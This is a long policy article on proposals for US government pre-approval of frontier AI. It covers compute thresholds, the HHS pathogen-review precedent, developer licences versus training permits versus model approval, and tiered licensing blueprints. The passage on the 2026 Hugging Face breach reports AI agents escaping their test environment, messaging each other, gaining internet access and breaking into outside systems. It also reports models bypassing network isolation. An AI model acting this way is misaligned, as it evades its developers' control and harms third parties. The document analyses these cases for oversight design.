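# Government pre-approval of frontier AI training and deployment: the domestic proposals and their record

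## What pre-approval means, and how experiments on dangerous pathogens are reviewed

Under government pre-approval of frontier AI, a company may not build or release a very capable AI model, or in some versions operate as an AI company at all, until a public authority approves. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since 2023, members of Congress, state legislators, academics and policy institutes in the United States have proposed many forms of pre-approval, and most of the proposals have stalled. Supporters worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could escape its developer's control, and that the harm would be hard to undo. Opponents doubt that officials could judge the models well, and they expect pre-approval to cause delays and favor the largest firms.

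Governments already require permission for medicines, aircraft and buildings. The nearest precedent for judging risky research case by case comes from biology, where the US government has reviewed proposals to make dangerous pathogens more dangerous.

### How a frontier model comes into use

A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, code and images, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This training run produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer then trains the model further, using smaller sets of examples, human ratings or tasks that a program can mark. This stage turns a text predictor into a usable assistant and can add abilities that the model lacked after the first run.

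Staff test the model during and after further training. They usually also start using it to write code or help with research, and this internal use can go on for months before anyone outside sees the model. The last step is deployment, when the developer makes the model available to outsiders. It can do this through an app or paid API that it can later shut off, or by publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

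A government can step in at several points. It can require a developer licence, which permits a company to build frontier models at all, a training permit for one planned training run, or a model approval before the developer releases or uses one finished model. It can also let developers work without prior permission but keep the power to issue an emergency order, which halts or restricts a model after someone finds a danger. The timing determines what evidence a reviewer has. Before a training run, the reviewer has only plans and forecasts. Before release, the reviewer can test the model itself, but by then thieves can steal the weights, and the developer's own staff may have relied on the model for some time.

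### The ladder of duties

Pre-approval is the heaviest of four duties that a law can place on people who do risky work. The lightest is registration. A car owner, for example, must register a name and address with the state so that it knows whom to look for. Notification adds a duty to report a particular act. A traveller who takes more than $10,000 in cash out of the United States must tell customs but does not need permission. Mandatory testing requires evidence. An American toy maker must have an approved laboratory test a children's toy and must certify the result, but no official approves the toy before it reaches a shop. Pre-approval requires permission before the work begins. A homeowner who wants to build an extension cannot start until the city issues a permit, and the city can refuse or demand a different design.

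If the authority stays silent, the work can go ahead under the three lighter duties but not under pre-approval. Drafters can blur this line, and they often have reasons to. For example, a notification rule may include a waiting period after which silence counts as consent, which lets officials object without having to answer every case. A testing rule becomes pre-approval if the law bars release until an official accepts the results.

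Institutions that do genetic-engineering research with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, must register a biosafety committee with NIH and update the registration every year. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing registration with a heavier duty, a written assurance that the institution will comply with the rules. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would then last four years. This would be pre-approval of the institution, much like a developer licence, and would in most cases leave review of individual experiments to the institution's own committee.

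### The compute threshold and the number 10^26

Any of these duties needs a trigger, and for frontier AI it is usually a compute threshold, meaning a number of training operations above which a rule applies. An operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The main attraction of counting compute is that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, while the model's abilities become known only afterwards, if then. The weakness is that compute is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold slowly becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

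The most common figure, 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), entered American policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report three things about what it called dual-use foundation models: their current and planned training activities and how they secured them; who held the weights and how they protected them; and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as help with biological weapons or self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

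The reporting rule provided for notification and some reporting of test results, but it did not let the Commerce Department refuse a training run or a release.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Officials cannot apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order set interim thresholds. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The interim threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its peak, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and 10^23 in about seventeen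 minutes. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at their theoretical peak. The order also left unclear whether compute used for further training counts towards the total, which matters more as developers spend more on that stage.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. By then the 10^26 threshold had appeared in state and federal bills, including California's SB 1047, which combined it with a cost test. A temporary reporting threshold had become a common starting point for deciding who would need a safety plan or a licence, though the order contains no argument that danger begins at 10^26.

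### How the US government reviewed enhanced pathogens

In 2012 two research teams published experiments in which they changed a deadly bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. The work was legitimate research into how pandemics begin, but it also produced viruses that might cause one. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments, those that give an organism new or stronger abilities, on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. NIH counted 21 affected projects. In 2016 a federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, concluded that a small subset of such work needed extra review. The White House science office (OSTP) asked departments to set up that review in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017).

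In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research*, known as the P3CO framework, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It covered any proposal that the funder could "reasonably anticipate" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death, and its danger had to result from an enhancement of its transmissibility or virulence. The definition excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and the products of disease surveillance and vaccine development.

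A proposal went through the following steps. NIH's ordinary scientific reviewers first had to find it worthwhile. Staff at the NIH institute that would pay for it, in practice the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), then decided whether it met the trigger. If it did, they sent it to a department-level group with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. The framework required the group to cover a wide range of fields: laboratory safety and security, medical countermeasures, law, ethics, public health and biodefence, besides the science itself. Its members applied eight criteria:

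- independent experts have found the research scientifically sound
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic
- the potential benefits to society justify the risks
- no feasible method would answer the same question equally well at less risk
- the researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents
- they will communicate the results responsibly
- the form of funding allows continuing oversight
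- the research is ethically justifiable

The group was to recommend against funding any proposal that failed one of the criteria. It could also recommend funding on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or added safeguards.

The group handled only four cases, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a public tally by ASPR, the HHS office that ran the process. Two were bird-flu projects that NIH first funded in 2013 and the 2014 pause interrupted. The group reviewed them in 2018 and accepted them with changes, and NIAID released the money in 2019. In the other two cases, referred in 2019 and 2024, ASPR reports that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID did not fund it.

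Congress's audit office, GAO, gives a different account of the 2019 case. Its *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the group found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers had switched to methods that involved no enhanced pathogens. On either account, NIH did not fund the risky experiments. But on GAO's account, the group had not rejected a single proposal in the framework's first five years, which makes the review look much more lenient.

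Four cases could mean that scientists rarely propose such work, or that funders seldom refer it. GAO's audit suggests that nobody could tell which. The group saw only what a funder chose to send, and HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some readers would take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. NIAID told its own staff in written guidance to err on the side of referral. As of March 2025, GAO still listed its recommendation for a standard as open. The advisory board also objected to the definition, warning that requiring both high transmissibility and high virulence could let risky research pass unexamined, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

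HHS also runs a programme whose trigger is much clearer but adapts poorly to new circumstances. Laboratories that hold a pathogen on the federal "select agent" list must generally register and accept inspections. Officials told GAO that they had hesitated to list new pathogens, such as the virus that causes COVID-19, because the paperwork would have burdened the clinics and laboratories fighting the outbreak. A compute threshold is similarly easy to apply but prone to cover the wrong things as circumstances change. A definition based on dangerous capability is closer to the "reasonably anticipated" standard, and depends heavily on the judgment of whoever first decides whether it applies.

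The framework's widest gap was that it covered only research HHS would fund, so a company or foundation could pay for the same experiment itself without the group's review. In 2016, the advisory board had urged the government to look for ways to cover such research regardless of who funded it. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money privately, so an AI scheme modelled on P3CO would need a statute or some other means of binding them, whereas HHS needed only a grant condition.

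In July 2026 the White House replaced the 2017 guidance behind the framework, along with a broader 2024 policy meant to succeed it. OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and sends borderline projects to a single review body for the whole government, with a target of 90 days per case. The policy also fixes part of the trigger: a project has the potential to produce a dangerous result if relevant experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood". According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work will take further legislation. In an update of 17 November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described private research as a matter for an interagency working group. The policy mostly excludes purely computational work, including the use of software to design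 a new organism, until someone proposes to make the organism.

### Five questions for any AI scheme

The pathogen process suggests five questions to put to an AI proposal. It does not answer all of them with a clean yes itself.

1. Is the unit a single experiment? HHS's group judged one project at a time and could look inside it: by ASPR's account, the 2019 project lost its enhanced-pathogen part and kept the rest. In AI the nearest equivalent is one planned training run, or something smaller, such as deliberately training a model to hack in order to see how good it becomes. A licence for a whole company does not qualify, because it covers work that nobody has planned yet.

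2. Does review come before the work starts? The answer depends on which work one means. Approval before release comes ahead of deployment, but it usually comes after training and internal use, and a drafter who fears theft of the weights or an accident inside the laboratory has to put the gate earlier.

3. Does an outsider judge the case? Independence has degrees. The scientists and their universities did not decide, but the HHS group sat in the same department as the funder, and the department kept its members' names confidential. HHS officials told GAO that staff had received threats. The 2026 policy requires the new body to name its members and to confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. For AI, a developer's own safety team is no outsider at all, and an auditor whom the developer picks and pays is a doubtful one.

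4. Does the reviewer weigh benefits and safer alternatives? A rule that asks only whether a model passes a danger test fails here, however strict the test. The search for alternatives is the more demanding half, since a reviewer has to know the field well enough to say how else one could learn the same thing. HHS's group made that judgement for both bird-flu projects in 2018 and found no equally good method with less risk. The 2026 policy keeps the comparison of risks and benefits but does not require the search for alternatives, and it leaves the new body to write its own criteria.

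5. Can the reviewer refuse, or attach conditions? Formally the HHS group could only advise, and NIH made the decision. Its advice carried weight because NIH controlled the money and could write the group's conditions into the grant. An older NIH rule is stricter for one narrow class of experiment: researchers with NIH funding need the NIH director's prior approval before they deliberately transfer drug-resistance traits to bacteria. An AI reviewer with no grant to withhold would need that kind of power in law, along with a penalty for developers who go ahead anyway.

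## Choosing what needs approval: the developer, the training run or the model

A law that requires approval must specify whether each approval covers a developer, one planned training run or one finished model. The choice determines how many cases the regulator must handle and which dangers it will learn about too late.

### Three things a regulator could approve

To grant a developer licence, the regulator would examine how the company vets staff, protects its model weights, tests its models and decides to stop a project that has gone wrong. It would decide before the company starts frontier work and again at each renewal, with inspections in between. Bank charters and nuclear reactor operating licences work roughly this way. The weakness is that a sound company can start a reckless project, and the licence does not require the regulator to review that project before work begins.

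For a training permit, the regulator examines a plan: how much compute the run will use, what the model will learn from, which computer systems it could reach, and what test result would make staff stop. The regulator decides once per run, before it starts, much as an official approves a building from its drawings. If the reviewer also asks whether the run is worth its risks and whether a safer one would answer the same question, the permit becomes experiment-level review, like the pathogen process at HHS. A permit can miss abilities that nobody forecast and anything that happens to the model after training.

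Under model approval, the regulator reviews a finished model's test results and safeguards, much as a drug regulator reviews trial results for a finished medicine. It decides before release, and again for each version that the law treats as new. The regulator has better evidence than it would when approving a developer or a training run, but gets it only after the model has been trained. Tests before release can understate what a model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no testing team can draw out a model's abilities as thoroughly as the internet will, so the thresholds need a margin for what testers miss.

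A law can combine these objects, as the tiered licences in several academic and policy-institute blueprints do.

### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would replace the compute threshold with a trigger based on the company. Their example would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Dean Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office; Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They do not argue for a licence, and they endorse none of the duties they list as possibilities, which range from public disclosure to constant supervision like that of nuclear plants.

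Ball and Ramakrishnan's first complaint is that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also improve when they have more computing time per question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Regulators could instead base the trigger directly on dangerous behaviour, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers a reason not to look for it.

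They also doubt that a law can define a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and build other software around them. A strict definition would send every small change to the regulator, and a loose one could leave a large change unreviewed.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an insider might sabotage a safety system. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after release, so a regulator can reasonably judge it once.

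The paper considers two objections. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and with five to ten frontier firms in the United States, this would be easy to spot. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier. The paper concedes that its approach might then be inadequate, and that it has no very good answer for how to regulate those firms.

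Much of this argument concerns what should trigger the law, and a drafter can accept it without choosing to license developers. A statute could cover only companies that spend more than $1 billion and still require them to get a permit for every large training run. That would remove the dispute over which companies the law covers, though officials would still have to define a training run.

### What a company licence leaves out

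A company licence gives the regulator little information about one dangerous run. The regulator learns that the company has a testing programme, a security team and a written safety protocol, but not whether staff used them on that run.

Companies may also fail to keep their written commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises within two years. If that is right, a licence that only requires a company to have a protocol would add little. The regulator would need power to judge whether the protocol is adequate and to check that staff follow it.

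### The Hugging Face breach and rules that start at release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they went looking for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

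The first signs came in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately during training runs began leaving each other messages on a shared internal system, and some gained internet access. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know its significance. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff judged that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

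A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered any of this, because OpenAI would never have filed an application. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports that the company has since mothballed the model. Even a review of the public product might have been falsely reassuring, because OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. A release review might never examine the laboratory setting, where the danger was greatest.

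The breach is weaker evidence for a training permit than it seems, because it happened during an evaluation. A permit that covered only training would not have covered it either, unless its conditions extended to testing. Model approval could even add to the risk, since a regulator that demands proof of what a model can do will require tests of this kind. To cover such an accident, a drafter therefore has to regulate how developers test unreleased models, including how they isolate and monitor them.

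Monitoring might have stopped this incident. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company made it afterwards with tools it had improved by studying the incident. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, and an inspector who read only the general policy could have missed the gap. But the failure to pass on the May warnings was an organisational fault, which is what a good licensing examiner looks for.

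OpenAI had already paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 September a model still in training bypassed its network isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

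Companies have moved towards earlier checks, at least on paper. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with Californian and European law, is narrower because it applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases.

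Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its legislative position within weeks. In October it offered lawmakers a draft under which the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for risk assessments before training or internal deployment. He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help build its successor, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

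### Judging a run before it starts

One problem with acting early is that regulators must rely on forecasts of what a model will be able to do. For several years developers could forecast a model's general performance from the size of its training run, using "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's accuracy to its compute and data. Caputo (2025) notes that these laws let regulators predict roughly how big an advance a run would produce, but that the forecasts become less useful as progress comes from methods other than ever larger initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that some dangerous abilities may be indeterminate until training is complete, and perhaps even afterwards.

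A permit office would face the same difficulty that HHS had with enhancements it could "reasonably anticipate", and would have less experience to draw on. It could still judge whether the developer has isolated the model, whether someone is watching it, and who has authority to stop the run. The permit would therefore be more useful for checking containment than for predicting danger.

Officials would also need a rule for where a run begins and ends. Developers restart failed runs, abandon some versions and use large models to train smaller ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide substantial parts of a project if the compute count leaves out repeated work and discarded branches. It favours counting the compute used for a "teacher" model whose outputs train another.

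### Checkpoints for a model that keeps changing

One-time approval suits a product that stays the same, such as a drug. An AI developer keeps training its model after release, connects it to new tools and lets it use more computation per answer, so within months the system in use may differ substantially from the one the regulator approved.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report regularly and also disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, whether or not they call the result a new model. A drafter could use the same test to require fresh approval, but agreeing on a measure of ability is difficult. In late November OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's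 chief scientist acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

The equivalent within a run is a staged checkpoint. Developers routinely save copies of the weights as training proceeds. A permit could require them to test a saved copy at fixed points and to continue only if the result stays within agreed limits. The regulator could then rely on measurements of the actual model instead of the original forecast.

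The more suddenly abilities appear, the closer together the checkpoints need to be. OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that models acquired one important skill, learning a task from examples in the prompt, over a fivefold increase in compute. Testing at every doubling would give at least two tests within that increase. A run that grows from 10^24 to 10^26 operations doubles between six and seven times, so it would need six checkpoints before the end.

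Each checkpoint lets the regulator stop the run, but also lets it delay the run while expensive chips sit idle. The law would have to set a deadline for the regulator's answer and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the run could continue without an answer, only its start would need pre-approval, and the developer would only have to notify the regulator at later stages.

OpenAI did something similar without a regulator in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The company first did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and test its safeguards.

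### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed making this kind of evidence a condition of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the operator must make the argument and support it with evidence. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that AI's unpredictability makes the same rigour hard to reach.

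OpenAI's proposal resembles a training permit, except that the company would grant it instead of a government. Several senior executives would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

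By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names an internal advisory group and a committee of its parent foundation's board as the bodies that may oversee these decisions. No government reviewer takes part. In a September paper on international standards, OpenAI said the standards it wanted would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

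A statute could still build on the practice of writing a safety case for each training run, because companies that already do this could send the safety case to an outside reviewer with little extra paperwork. The reviewer would need the expertise to challenge the safety case and the legal power to refuse approval.

### The three objects compared

The workload figures below are rough estimates based on Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of five to ten US frontier firms. They assume that licences last four years, as in NIH's proposed assurance, and that each firm starts three covered runs and makes four covered releases each year. By comparison, HHS's pathogen group handled four cases in total.

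| Object of approval | Timing | Evidence available | Decisions a year | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | Before frontier work starts, then at renewal | Security, staffing, governance, safety protocol and past conduct | About 1 to 3 | One dangerous project inside a well-run company |
| Training permit | Before each run, and at checkpoints if the law requires them | Plans, forecasts and containment measures; test results at checkpoints | 15 to 30, plus 90 to 180 with six checkpoints per run | Abilities nobody forecast, and testing or use after the run |
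| Model approval | Before each release or major update | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | 20 to 40 | Theft, accidents and internal use before release, and models the developer never releases |

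## Designing a tiered licence: the academic and policy-institute blueprints

A law can exempt small models, require registration or testing for a middle group, and require permission only for the few that look dangerous. Academics, advocacy groups and policy institutes proposed many such designs in the two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The designs sort models by training compute, by what a model can do, or by how much the developer spends. They also differ on whether a developer needs approval before training or only before release.

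### Registration as a first step

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argue in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments know only what the companies choose to tell them. They propose a confidential national registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, set "near and slightly above the capabilities" of GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. In the United States, the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry, and Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly think existing law might allow it to start without a new statute.

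A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, including at least de-registration. De-registration would take the model off the market, because the proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Since the ban would apply to customers too, a bank buying access to a model could ask for proof of registration.

This comes closer to pre-approval than the word "registration" suggests. No official would judge whether the model is safe, and Hadfield and her co-authors attach no other duties for now. But if officials can leave an incomplete filing pending, and nobody may use the model in the meantime, they have a veto in practice. A drafter who wants only a registry should write that registration takes effect on filing.

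The three see registration as a foundation for licensing, because it would give officials a list of developers and some experience of the technology. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, set out a fuller version in *AI Model Registries* (2024), written in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. Developers would report each qualifying model before public deployment, so the government might never hear of a model that a company kept for its own use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

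Future of Life Institute (2023), the non-profit behind that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, proposed a tiered scheme with separate requirements for training and deployment. The second level covers models with early and unreliable signs of dangerous ability. Their developers must register with their national authority, and authorities in each jurisdiction where people can use the model must audit its safety. The third level covers models that could cause major harm and has a compute trigger of 10^26 operations.

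### Approval before release, and the case for an earlier licence

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) adapts the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval process for Class III medical devices, the riskiest category. The institute, a British research body, reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts. Under the FDA process, a device maker agrees a testing protocol with the agency, then must show that the device is safe and effective before testing it on people and again before selling it.

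For AI, the institute recommends requiring approval before a model goes on the market, with outside audits and the burden of proof on the developer. High-risk uses might need a second approval, and existing agencies would review uses in their own sectors. After release, developers would report accidents and near misses, and the law would require them to restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

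This design has no full equivalent of the FDA's review before human trials. Developers would have to notify regulators of large training runs and share information about them, but would not have to wait for permission. The institute would require approval at market entry because it sees this as the most obvious point at which risks can spread. Other rules would have to cover theft and internal use of models.

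The paper also does not specify what would trigger review or what standard a model would have to meet. It focuses on the most capable models of its time, such as GPT-4, and concedes that defining the approval gate will take significant work. The FDA usually judges a device for a narrow use, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to judge. For this reason, the AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* concludes that the FDA's approach suits applications better than the models underneath them.

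The Ada Lovelace Institute's blueprint is more specific about money than most. It proposes funding an AI regulator at least as well as the regulators for aviation or nuclear power, and notes that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. Large developers might pay part of the cost.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes safety standards, a registration and reporting system that shows regulators what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing is the strongest of its enforcement options. It recommends licensing only where evidence points to a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and it warns that licensing the models of 2023 could create excessive burdens. The contributors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft,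 though not all of them endorse every claim.

To get a licence to deploy a model widely, the developer would have to show that it had met the standards. The suggested minimum standards are a risk assessment covering dangerous abilities and controllability, scrutiny by outside experts, a fixed protocol linking the assessed risk to the release decision, and monitoring after release. The protocol could also allow release with extra safeguards.

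They argue for a second licence, for development, because models can be stolen or used internally before release, and some are never released to the public. As precedents, they cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the select agent programme for dangerous pathogens.

The development licence would require security against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. An official would check that the company makes these assessments, but would not necessarily approve each run. The paper notes that a law could license either the activity or the company, and does not choose between them. It cites a survey in which 94% of 51 experts agreed that developers should assess risks before training. This is some support for the practice, but little evidence on whether the government should have to approve the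 result.

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as those that *could* have sufficiently dangerous abilities, and suggest a very high level of compute as a first way to identify them. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for regulation, and they name no agency, so a legislature could not enact the paper as written. The penalties they discuss range from public naming and fines to loss of the licence. They also want governments to invest in standards, testing methods and expert staff, since rules written too early could lock in the wrong requirements.

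### Licensing private regulators

Governments may struggle to hire people who can keep up with the developers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark therefore propose that the government license private regulators. The paper builds on a design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government sets the required outcomes, and companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed private firm or non-profit. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, checks compliance and penalises breaches. It may also develop new tools, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. The government checks that the private regulators achieve the required outcomes.

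Several licensed regulators in each field would compete for customers. The government would set the standard for protecting the public, so regulators are not meant to compete on that. The scheme itself has no compute threshold or tiers, and whether a developer needs approval before training would depend on its regulator's rules.

Outcomes are hard to measure for frontier models. With delivery robots, officials could count collisions and take action against a regulator whose customers had too many. Catastrophes from frontier models have not yet happened, so officials would have to judge how carefully each regulator tests, which requires much of the expertise they were trying to do without. Developers would also have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

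### The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill

The most detailed licensing text among these blueprints is a model bill, a draft that an outside group writes in the hope that a legislator will take it up. The Center for AI Policy (2024) presented the bill in April 2024 as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*.

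The bill creates a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head needs Senate confirmation. Senior officials may not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. The agency sorts systems into four tiers:

- **Tier 1, low concern:** initially any system that used "less than 10^24 FLOP during its final training run". (FLOP here means arithmetic operations.) Its developer has no duties.
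- **Tier 2, medium concern:** initially any system that used at least 10^24 and does not qualify for a higher tier. The developer registers a training plan in advance, giving the maximum compute, the purpose and the location, and then tests the system every month. If it scores 80% on any of a set of listed benchmarks, the developer must report this and stop training.
- **Tier 3, high concern:** any system with an ability that could pose major security risks, or with abilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The developer needs permits.
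- **Tier 4, extremely high concern:** the agency would define this within 12 months of the bill's passage and set deployment requirements within 30.

Tier 3 has separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. Each permit covers one system, and a substantial change to the model or its user base requires a new application. Developers of specialised products, such as those for fraud detection or weather forecasting, can use a form of less than two pages.

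An applicant for a training permit must describe the most capable system it intends to produce and explain why that system would be safe. It must also submit a theory predicting how the system's abilities will develop, a plan for halting if the prediction fails, a compute budget, and measures to stop the model escaping. For deployment, the applicant needs evidence that the model behaves as intended under plausible conditions, and plans for monitoring it and shutting it down. The agency can add conditions such as outside audits, limits on compute or compulsory insurance.

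Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls AI judges, score each application with help from private technical experts. They have 60 days to approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A refused applicant can go to an appeals board and then to the courts.

The training permit is close to experiment-level review. The main gap is that the training criteria, as Mowshowitz lists them, cover how the developer will control the risk but not whether a less risky run would answer the same question.

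Mowshowitz supports much of the bill but worries about the scoring. The bill lists the factors but sets no pass mark, and one factor is the applicant's reputation, so an official who distrusts a company could refuse it even if it followed every written rule. He also doubts that a high-concern model with published weights could pass, because its developer could not trace users, prevent modification or shut the model down. However, the bill tells officials to weigh the benefits of open release and forbids automatic refusal.

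The criminal penalties are severe and oddly graded. A developer that trains after a refusal, or knowingly breaks the conditions of a permit, commits a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. As Mowshowitz points out, this gives a developer that expects a refusal a reason not to apply. A drafter should make the penalty for acting without a permit at least as heavy as the penalty for defying a refusal or breaking a permit's conditions.

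The president could also declare an emergency for up to a year, allowing the government to suspend permits, seize weights or halt all frontier work. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied to one critic in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

### ControlAI's lower thresholds and outright bans

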